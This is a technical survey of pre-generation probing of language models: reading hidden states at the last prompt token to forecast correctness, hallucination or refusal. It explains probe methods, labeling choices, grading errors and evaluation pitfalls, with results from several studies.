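# Predicting a Language Model's Behavior from Its Hidden State at the Last Prompt Token

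## What is the last prompt token, and what can be read there?

Pre-generation probing forecasts what a language model will do with a prompt before the model starts its reply. After processing the prompt, the model has a long list of numbers for each token, or piece of text, and it computes the first word of its answer from the list at the last token. Researchers save that list, let the model answer as usual, and then train a small classifier to predict the outcome from the numbers alone, such as a correct or wrong answer, an invented fact, a refusal, or compliance with a harmful request. Some researchers want an early warning that takes less work than generating an answer and checking it. Others want to know how much of an answer is determined before the model starts writing, which is a harder question that accurate predictions alone can't settle.

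### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

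A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so each position carries a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream:

h after layer n = embedding + what layer 1 added + … + what layer n added

A hidden state is the vector h at one position after one layer. It has 2,048 components in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 8,192 in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Because layers only add to the stream, information from one layer stays there until a later layer cancels it. This gives some reason to expect that the information can be read with a weighted sum of the components.

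These models use causal attention, so the hidden state at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. The last position is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) rely on this restriction in *Character Information in Language Models*, a study of spelling. In the sentence "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence.", the hidden states at "cat" can depend only on "The word" and "cat". If a prompt gives some facts and then asks a question about them, the model computes its hidden states at the facts without using the question.

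A position's access to earlier tokens doesn't determine what its hidden state contains. In the same study, a linear classifier predicted a word's length from the states at the word's own tokens, in a sentence that asked nothing. Its accuracy was only 0.003 higher than that of a baseline given only which letters the word contains. At the end of a prompt that gave three solved examples and then asked for the length, the margin was 0.383. The 16 models had computed the length at the last position, where the prompt called for it.

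Properties of the reply can also be read there. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a probe that estimates the reply's length from the hidden state at the last prompt token. On natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a constant guess. In one case, though, a regression that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of that improvement.

### The position itself

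Generation starts with prefill, a single pass over the entire prompt, and the model writes its first token from the result. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) saves the state at the last prompt position during prefill, after the embedding and after each layer. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so this gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or 59,392 numbers per question.

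Kazei gives three reasons for choosing that position. Causal attention makes it the only one that can summarize the whole prompt. The final layer's state there is also one linear step away from the scores of the first answer token, so whatever a linear probe finds in it is available to the model's output step as well. And no generated text has entered it, whereas a state at a later token mixes what the model had to go on with what it has already written. (Engineers also use "prefilling" for something different, namely writing the first words of the reply on the model's behalf so that it continues from them.)

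The last token of the prompt usually comes from a chat template rather than from the user. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so software wraps each message in a template with control tokens that mark who is speaking. Many templates end with tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message.

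Model families differ in how they end the prompt. In the templates listed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Qwen prompts end with a marker that opens a turn, followed by the word "assistant" and a line break. Llama 2 prompts have no assistant marker and end with the tag that closes the user's instruction. The Llama 3.2 template, reproduced in *DUET* (2026), puts "assistant" between two header markers. Templates for reasoning models can also add a marker that opens the model's thinking. According to *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), the template of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B appends this marker and then a line break.

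The vector under study is therefore often the hidden state of a line break. This is convenient because a Qwen prompt ends with the same line break whatever the user asked. The line break always starts from the same embedding, so any difference between two prompts' hidden states there must have come through attention.

Some papers, however, use the last token of the user's own text. At that token and at every template token after it, the model has already processed the whole request. Yet *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that two groups of prompts, harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, swap clusters between the two positions. Removing the template tokens also made every model in that study refuse harmful requests less often. Anyone comparing two papers on "the last token" should therefore first check which token each paper uses.

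### Two ways to fit a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies each component of the state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and compares the sum with a cutoff. The probe's weights usually come from one of two methods.

Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Training finds the weights w and constant b that make the recorded outcomes most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights.

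The difference-of-means probe needs no search. Take the average of the states that preceded correct answers and the average of those that preceded wrong ones. Call the first minus the second w, and the midpoint between them μ. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, then score a new state h by how far it lies from the midpoint along the line that joins the two averages:

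score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

In two dimensions, suppose the correct class averages (2, 1) and the wrong class (0, 1). Then w = (2, 0), ‖w‖ = 2, and μ = (1, 1). For a new state h = (1.5, 3), the difference h − μ is (0.5, 2). Its dot product with w is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1, and dividing by ‖w‖ gives a score of 0.5. The score is positive, so the state falls on the correct class's side. The second component of h is 3, well away from both averages, but it doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second component.

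The two methods can give different directions, because logistic regression accounts for how the states scatter around their averages, while the other method uses only the averages. Kazei compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B for predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, and found an angle of 63 degrees between the directions.

With little data, the cruder difference-of-means method may be safer than penalized regression. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses 100 prompts that pose a conflict of values. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The paper fitted directions separately on each half of the prompts. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The two penalized-regression directions had a similarity of only 0.29, although they separated the unseen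 prompts about as well. A probe can evidently forecast well along a direction that another sample of prompts would not reproduce, which is a concern for anyone who wants to interpret the direction.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are correct, is hard to interpret without knowing how common each outcome is. Kazei's test of refusals against wrong answers has 549 questions, of which the model answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. Always predicting a wrong answer would be correct 73.2% of the time, so the probe's 89.4% accuracy is a gain of 16 points over that baseline. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, corrects for this imbalance because any constant forecast scores 0.5. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.874.

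AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the preferred measure in most of the literature. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose three questions the model will answer correctly score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and two it will get wrong score 0.3 and −0.4. The question it will answer correctly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the mix of classes. AUROC also needs no cutoff, so it suits a difference-of-means score, which is not a probability. However, a good AUROC doesn't give a user a cutoff or show that the scores work as probabilities. Kazei's probe had an AUROC of 0.944 on its refusal test.

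### From prompts to a test score

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a typical workflow. They ran each question through the model and stored the hidden states at its last token. They then let the model generate an answer, always taking the most probable next token, and marked it right or wrong against a reference. Finally, they computed the probe's direction from one part of the questions and measured AUROC on another. Training the probe took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 2,560 questions gave the same performance as the full 48,540.

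Probes need to be tested on held-out prompts because a probe with 8,192 weights and 100 training examples can fit even random labels perfectly. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which worked with those numbers, trained on four fifths of the prompts and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until each fifth had been the test set. To measure chance performance, it also shuffled the labels and reran the entire procedure 200 times per layer. From layer 16 onward, the real labels gave higher scores than all 200 shuffled runs, with balanced accuracy peaking at 0.866.

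The choice of layer needs the same care. Probing every layer gives a few dozen scores, each partly due to chance. Suppose 29 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and the test set added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score would then average about 0.74. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real upward bias is smaller. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this bias. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions only for this. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead picked the layer by cross-validation within the training set.

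Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measure how much choosing the layer by test score inflates the result. Their selection penalty is the best test score over all layers minus the test score of the layer chosen on validation data. It averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case, but their models process brain recordings, and some had very small test sets. For language models, Acharya and colleagues found a difference of only 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy. An inflation of that size matters little if the margin between a probe and competing methods is 16 points, but it can account for most of a two-point margin, and some margins are that small.

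Even a properly chosen layer can score lower on test data than on validation data. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares the two scores for 12 language models. The test score was lower in nine, and the gap averaged 4.3% of the score, with a maximum of 14.1%. The layer can do even worse on data of a different kind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that the usual validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for two lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and that these layers were weak or near chance on most of the other evaluations.

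Even a high score on properly held-out prompts does not show that the probe has found anything that could not be inferred from the prompt's text, or that it would work on another dataset. It also does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found, or that the outcome is already fixed when the first token appears.

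## How is a model's future behavior turned into labels?

Researchers create the labels for training a pre-generation probe by letting the model reply to each prompt and grading what it wrote. Each label therefore applies to one model, under one prompt format and one decoding setting. If another model answers the same question differently, the question may get a different label for that model.

Decoding settings alone can change many of the labels. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) studies how well models turn tree-structured expressions into text and back. Microsoft's Phi-4 succeeded on 35.7% of the expressions at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and 13.9% at temperature 1, where the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities. Accuracy on expressions five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on those two levels deep stayed between 53% and 63%. So the temperature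 affected which prompts counted as failures as well as how many.

The labels also depend on the model's reasoning effort. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 40% of them at its lowest reasoning setting and 93.3% at its highest. A probe trained on the low-effort labels would mostly learn to predict failures that don't occur at high effort.

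### One greedy answer or several samples

The label that takes the least compute comes from a single greedy answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this label and list it as a limitation because it doesn't capture the randomness of generation. Lugoloobi and colleagues used it alongside three labels that need several samples. Maj@5 records whether the most frequent of five sampled answers is correct, pass@5 records whether at least one of the five is correct, and the success rate is the share of correct answers among 5 or 50 samples.

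Pass@5 and Maj@5 labels can differ for the same question. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of answering it correctly on each attempt. Pass@5 marks the question as solved if at least one of five attempts is correct, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Maj@5 marks it as solved if the most common answer is correct, which has a probability of only about 0.16 if the wrong answers are all the same.

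It is less clear which label is easiest to predict. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 with greedy labels and 0.76 with majority-vote (Maj@5) labels, and they suggest that greedy decoding makes the target less noisy. But these figures average three test sets of very different sizes. On the 5,000 MATH questions, the scores were 0.837 and 0.838. About four fifths of the gap comes from the 30 AIME problems, of which the model solved two with greedy decoding and five by majority vote. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy labels scored lower than Maj@5, at 0.68 against 0.85, but that model solved only one AIME problem by majority vote and none with greedy decoding. Lugoloobi and colleagues also conclude that yes-or-no success is easier to predict than the success rate, but they score predictions of the success rate by rank correlation and on a different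 dataset, so that comparison is weak evidence too.

Refusals also vary between samples. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which refusal decisions flipped between random seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The label from a single reply matched the label from several samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the flipping may come from the grading, because one of the two judge models ran at its default temperature of 1.0.

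### The soft label

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that a yes-or-no label is the wrong target. Before the model has written anything, there is only a probability p that its answer will be wrong. They estimate p by sampling N = 10 answers at temperature 1 and grading each one. With Z = 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the soft label is the error share:

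soft label = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N) / N

Their argument for this estimate is a standard one about repeated coin flips. Each Z equals p on average, so the error share also equals p on average, which means it is unbiased. If the samples are independent and T of the N samples are wrong, any particular sequence of grades has probability pᵀ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵀ. This depends on the grades only through T, so their order adds no information about p. T/N is the only function of T that is unbiased for every possible p, so by the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem it has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimates.

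The label's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true error rate and N is the number of samples. For p = 0.3, that is 0.46 with one sample and 0.145 with ten, so even ten samples give a rough label. The theorem compares only unbiased estimates, and an estimate pulled toward the average error rate across prompts could have a smaller total error.

A greedy label has a different problem. It is always 0 or 1 for a given prompt, and its distance from p doesn't shrink with more samples because there is nothing to average. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe two extreme cases:

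- The single most probable answer is correct, but most of the probability is spread over many wrong ones. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 and 90 wrong answers have 0.01 each, the greedy label is "correct" while the model is wrong 90% of the time when it samples.
- The most probable answer is wrong, but nearly all the probability is spread over different wordings of the correct answer. The greedy label is then "wrong" for a question that the model almost always gets right.

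Whether this is a flaw depends on how people will use the model. If they decode greedily, they want to forecast the greedy answer, and the error rate at temperature 1 is only a stand-in for it. Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested probes only at the temperature that produced their labels.

The usual loss for training a forecast q on a soft label s is −s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q). If three of ten sampled answers are wrong, s is 0.3 and the loss is smallest at q = 0.3. This loss equals the average loss over ten yes-or-no labels, one for each answer, so a researcher can keep one row per answer and get the same result. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trains its probes on one yes-or-no label per sampled answer and notes that this drives their output toward the observed probability of a correct answer.

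Soft labels require ten generations per prompt, which may not be the best use of them. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's error bound, the part due to sampling shrinks with the square root of m × N, where m is the number of prompts and N is the number of samples per prompt. One sample on each of 10,000 prompts therefore reduces that part as much as ten samples on each of 1,000. The rest of the bound depends only on the number of prompts, so if new prompts are easy to find, they should help more than repeated samples.

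### What soft labels gained

Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared greedy and soft labels on five models and three question-answering datasets. Their probe uses a learned weighting of all the prompt tokens, not just the last one. Switching from greedy to soft labels raised the probe's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780 for Gemma-4-E2B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the gains in hundredths of AUROC.

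| Dataset | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Mean over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.5 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 4.8 (Gemma-4-E2B) | 3.1 |
| Natural Questions | 1.2 (Llama-2-7B) | 3.5 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 2.2 |
| HotpotQA | 0 (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E2B) | 8.1 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 2.8 |

These gains are useful, but the evidence for them is a little inconsistent and incomplete. The two zero gains on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, come from scores that match to the second decimal, which would be unusual for separately trained probes. In a separate test of the number of samples, AUROC for Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA rose from 0.575 with three samples to 0.591 with ten. The main results give 0.655 for the same model, dataset and number of samples, a difference larger than the gain from soft labels. The paper also doesn't specify whether its test outcomes came from greedy or sampled answers.

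On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, soft labels lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that soft labels don't help when the answer is a single token. But a less noisy estimate of the same quantity shouldn't lower AUROC that much, so something else probably went wrong. With greedy labels, the same kind of probe scored exactly 0.500 on Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that training may have failed there too.

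Other soft labels did worse than the plain error share. The most natural alternative is the distance in meaning between each sampled answer and the reference answer. Averaged over models, probes trained on this label reached 0.547 on SQuAD, compared with 0.795 for probes trained on the error share. Closeness in meaning is a poor measure of correctness because a wrong year, for example, is very close in meaning to the right one.

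Another problem is that a label combining greedy and sampled answers can change with the number of samples. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates success rates from K continuations of a partly solved mathematics problem, one greedy and the rest sampled. If G is 1 when the greedy continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, and r is the success rate of the sampled ones, the label averages (G + (K − 1)r)/K. With G = 1 and r = 0.3, that is 0.39 for K = 8 and 0.34 for K = 16.

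### Graders and their errors

These labels depend on telling right answers from wrong ones. For short factual answers, researchers usually compare the text with a reference answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept an answer if it contains the reference, or if it shares enough wording with the reference and a second model rates the two as close enough in meaning. Checking for containment takes little compute, but it would accept "It was Lyon, not Paris" when the reference is "Paris".

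The choice of grader can change which detector looks good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used a language model to regrade answers that earlier work had graded with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The AUROC of one detector, based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, fell by as much as 45.9%. The detectors' AUROC scores under the two graders had a correlation of only 0.55. These detectors aren't prompt probes and need no training on labels, so the whole change came from the test labels.

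Judge models handle paraphrases better. *HALP* (2026), which forecasts hallucinations in models that answer questions about images, found that its GPT-4 judge agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that two judge models agreed with each other but not with the human label in about 9% of examples. The GPT judge labeled relatively few examples as hallucinations and the Gemini judge labeled many more, so the choice of judge also affects how common the positive label is.

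Code is easier to grade because unit tests can run it. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) labels a repair attempt 1 or 0 only if the tests ran. It leaves the label empty if the attempt timed out or its environment failed to start, since a test that never ran is not evidence of a wrong solution.

For harmful requests, a grader has to judge both whether the model refused and whether the reply is harmful. A search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" misses refusals worded differently, and it counts a reply that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. A harm classifier, a model trained to recognize harmful text, can label a useless reply harmless even though the model never refused. Studies that use different graders may therefore give the same reply different labels.

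Random grading errors mostly make a probe look worse than it is. If a grader flips 10% of the labels at random in a balanced test set, a probe that perfectly separates the true classes will score an AUROC of about 0.90. Systematic errors are more worrying because the probe can learn them. The grader in Subhnil and colleagues' study marked some correct yes-or-no answers as wrong because the model wrote "true" or "false". A probe trained on these labels could lower its loss by recognizing yes-or-no questions, without learning anything about whether the model can solve them.

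In that study, correcting the labels had little effect on the main result, changing AUROC by at most 0.004. Another of the study's classifiers takes a failed attempt and predicts whether the problem was too hard for the model from the start or the attempt went wrong partway. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this classifier beat the best method without hidden states by 0.055, and by 0.083 once the researchers removed problems with grading defects. They note that the gap may have grown because the defective cases can be identified from the question text.

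### Wrong, refused and cut off

A grader with only two labels, "correct" and "wrong", has to mark every other kind of reply as wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and their probe gave these replies lower scores than the wrong answers the model attempted. A probe can do well on such labels largely by predicting when the model will decline to answer.

When the negative class contains both abstentions and real errors, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each group, weighted by group size. Suppose half the "wrong" replies are abstentions, which the probe separates from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.95, and half are real errors, which it separates with an AUROC of 0.65. The reported AUROC would be 0.80, but someone using the probe to detect confident errors would get only 0.65. Kazei avoids this problem by labeling wrong answers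 and refusals separately.

Real errors can also have different causes. Subhnil and colleagues sort failed attempts into three groups: those where the problem was beyond the model's ability, those that one step made unrecoverable, and those that stayed recoverable at every step they checked. A single "wrong" label merges all three, even though starting over is unlikely to help in the first case and may help in the other two.

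Truncated replies can also be mislabeled as errors, because a reply that reaches its length limit has no final answer and many graders will mark it wrong. Subhnil and colleagues capped each continuation at 4,096 tokens, so a correct solution that needed 5,000 more tokens would presumably count as a failure. They also counted answers that the grader couldn't parse as wrong, which affected 2,853 attempts by the smaller model and 2,994 by the larger. A probe can partly predict a reply's length from the last prompt token, so if many replies are truncated, it may do well by predicting length.

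Researchers often balance the two classes as well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which their models had moderate accuracy, so that both classes were large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model answers directly, and predicts whether this recovers the correct answer. Copying a state recovered the answer for only 17% of the states in Llama 3.1 8B, so the probe trains on a balanced set, and the paper reports AUROC.

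AUROC is still meaningful after balancing the classes, but the probe's raw probabilities are too high for a rare outcome. Multiplying the probe's odds by the ratio of positives to negatives in the real data corrects them. With 17% positives, an output of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.17, and an output of 0.8 becomes 0.45.

### Semantic entropy

Some questions have no answer key, and for those researchers can measure how much the model disagrees with itself. Semantic entropy does this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups:

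H = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

If seven of ten answers name Paris in various wordings, two name Lyon and one names Nice, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy with natural logarithms is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Grouping answers by meaning keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as disagreement.

According to Miftakhova and Zaytsev, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, and the probes also worked before generation, though less accurately. For mathematics, Lugoloobi and colleagues compute a simpler version of semantic entropy from the final answers alone, because checking whether two numbers are equal doesn't require judging their meaning.

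Semantic entropy measures inconsistency, so it misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the model gives the same false date ten times, the entropy is 0 and the error share is 1. A probe trained on semantic entropy would learn to classify that question as safe.

### Samples of one prompt on both sides of the split

Sampling several answers per prompt can leak training data into the test set. Sampling starts only after prefill, so all ten answers to a prompt share one hidden state at the last prompt token. If each answer is a separate row and a random split puts seven in the training set and three in the test set, the probe is tested on a vector it was trained on. It can then score well by memorizing that prompt's error rate. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the data by prompt, so that all answers to a prompt stay in the same set.

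Subhnil and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this precaution. Their probes used hidden states from generated text, which differ between attempts at the same problem but are still related. When they split the data by attempt, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with the training set. AUROC was 0.8165 for both models, close to the 0.814 and 0.809 they got with a proper split.

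Leakage had a much larger effect on a finer comparison. The researchers measured how much more often the probe missed attempts that one step had made unrecoverable than attempts that stayed recoverable throughout. They had decided beforehand to ignore any difference below 0.08. For the smaller model, the difference was 0.037 with the proper split and 0.085 with the leaky one, so leakage would have turned a negative result into a positive one while the headline AUROC looked normal. The risk may be greater at the last prompt token, where the repeated vectors are identical.

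If each prompt has one row, soft labels avoid exact repeats, but near-duplicates can still leak between the training and test sets. Two paraphrases of a question will probably have similar hidden states and similar labels. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* handles a version of this problem in software repair by holding out entire code repositories, so its probe is never tested on bugs from a project it was trained on.

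## Can a probe tell in advance whether the answer will be right?

Given one trivia question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, a probe at the last prompt token gives the first a higher score about three times in four, and sometimes a little more often. Results on mathematics vary more. It is also hard to tell what the probe is detecting. A high score could mean that the model has stored the fact, that it is confident, or that the question is easy for almost any model, and these don't always occur together.

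### Early work, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They added an extra output to the model and read it at the last token of the question. The training target for each question was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled at temperature 1. On held-out questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Training changed the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe in the strict sense. The result shows how well a model can learn to predict its own success, and the hidden states of an unmodified model may contain less information about it.

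Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, studied questions paired with a passage that sometimes lacks the answer. They trained a linear probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions to flag the unanswerable ones from the last layer's state at the first generated token. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags. F1 ranged from 75.5 to 90.4 out of 100 across three models and three datasets.

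The label here is a property of the question and its passage, so a good score doesn't mean the probe can predict what the model will do. Under the same plain prompt, the models usually answered the unanswerable questions. If declining to answer counts as flagging a question as unanswerable, Flan-T5's own F1 on Natural Questions was 5.7, compared with 86.1 for the probe on its hidden states. Telling the model in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised its own score to 85.6. The information also had some effect on behavior, since erasing the linear trace of answerability from another model's state at the first token lowered its F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 31.2.

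Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used a prompt with no question in it, only the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. Their probe, KEEN, takes the hidden states at the name's last token and averages them over three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way through the network. From this average it predicts what share of questions about that person, place or thing the model will answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 names with about five questions each. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, so the probe accounted for roughly a third to a little under half of the variation. Even a perfect probe would have a correlation below 1, because five questions give only a rough measure of what a model knows about a name. If the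 model knows half of what one could ask, its accuracy on five questions has a standard error of about 0.22.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, came closest to the setup that later studies use. They trained a small nonlinear network on Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the last token of the query to predict whether the reply would be a hallucination. Its accuracy averaged 84.32% across 15 kinds of task, with 96% on converting numbers and 74% on dialogue. Three automatic measures graded each reply, and the study labeled only the replies on which all three agreed. This made the test easier by removing many of the borderline replies, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

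### Six models and 60,000 trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested more directly what a linear probe can find in an unmodified model. They asked six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 60,000 TriviaQA questions. Each prompt included three solved examples to keep the answers in a format that software could grade. The models decoded greedily, and the probe was a difference-of-means direction.

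They also tried three methods that don't use hidden states. Two predict success from an embedding of the question, a vector of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. One uses logistic regression, and the other uses boosted decision trees, a nonlinear method. The third prompts the model itself to give its confidence from 0 to 100%. The table gives each method's AUROC on TriviaQA.

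| Model | Best layer | Hidden-state direction | Text, logistic regression | Text, boosted trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.619 |
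| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.515 |

The direction predicted whether answers would be right far better than the models' stated confidence did. But logistic regression on the question text did better than the direction for five of the six models, and the boosted trees did better for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. So these results show no advantage from using the hidden state on the kind of data the direction was trained on.

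That doesn't mean the hidden state contains less information than the text embedding, because the comparison changes both the input and the classifier. A difference-of-means direction uses only two averages, while logistic regression and boosted trees can fit the data much more closely. A fairer test would run all three classifiers on both inputs. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the simple direction to test whether a single direction in the hidden states separates the two outcomes. Their evidence for it comes mainly from other factual datasets, where it usually beat the text predictors.

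AUROC was low in the early layers of every model and leveled off around the middle. This is consistent with the model having to identify what the question is about and retrieve related information before its state differs much between questions it can and can't answer. Because the curve is so flat after the middle layers, the exact layer that scored best matters less, and Llama 3.3 70B's layer 76 probably isn't special.

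Finding the direction also takes little data. Performance was already robust with 160 questions and matched that of the full set with 2,560, and the larger models needed fewer. This supports the idea that models represent correctness linearly, but less strongly than Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues claim. The method estimates two averages, which takes few examples whenever the averages are reasonably far apart, whether or not the hidden states also contain a nonlinear signal that the method would miss.

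### Mathematics and reasoning

One would expect success to be harder to predict on mathematics problems than on trivia questions. The model has often retrieved a trivia fact by the end of the prompt, and the answer takes only a few tokens. A mathematics problem may take hundreds of tokens of working, and an arithmetic error partway through can make the final answer wrong.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models worked through problems with a chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes the final answer. For each model and each of three datasets, the researchers collected 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model had solved. They trained a small neural network on the state at the last prompt token, one layer at a time. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of network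 on BERT, an older text model that received only the prompt. The table shows accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Llama, probe | Llama, BERT | Mistral, probe | Mistral, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Olympiad (competition problems) | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |

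The probe did better in all six comparisons, but some of the margins are small. With 1,000 test problems, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so Mistral's 1.6-point margin on cn-k12 could easily be chance. The Llama margins on AQuA and Olympiad are more convincing. Human graders also checked the Llama test answers, whereas GPT-4o mini graded the Mistral ones.

A more serious worry is that replies were capped at 512 tokens. Llama's replies to the Olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens, so many of them probably were cut off and counted as wrong. For both models, the probe's accuracy and the average reply length are lowest on AQuA, higher on cn-k12 and highest on Olympiad. Three datasets are too few to prove a link, but the probe may partly be predicting whether a problem needs more than 512 tokens.

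These probes are unlikely to work by checking an answer the model has already computed. Llama solved 50% of the AQuA problems with a chain of thought but only 9.2% without one. When it had to answer directly, it got wrong 87% of the problems it had solved by reasoning. In those cases the model couldn't yet produce the right answer at the end of the prompt, so the probe must have relied on something else, such as how hard the problem looked.

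For models that reason at greater length, the best evidence comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B. The first three columns of figures below are averages over three mathematics datasets, with labels based on a majority vote over five answers. The last two columns are rank correlations with the model's success rate on about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school competition. "Words" is a linear model whose only input is how often each word appears in the problem, with rare words weighted more heavily.

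| Reasoning effort | Solved | Probe, AUROC | Words, AUROC | Probe, correlation | Words, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

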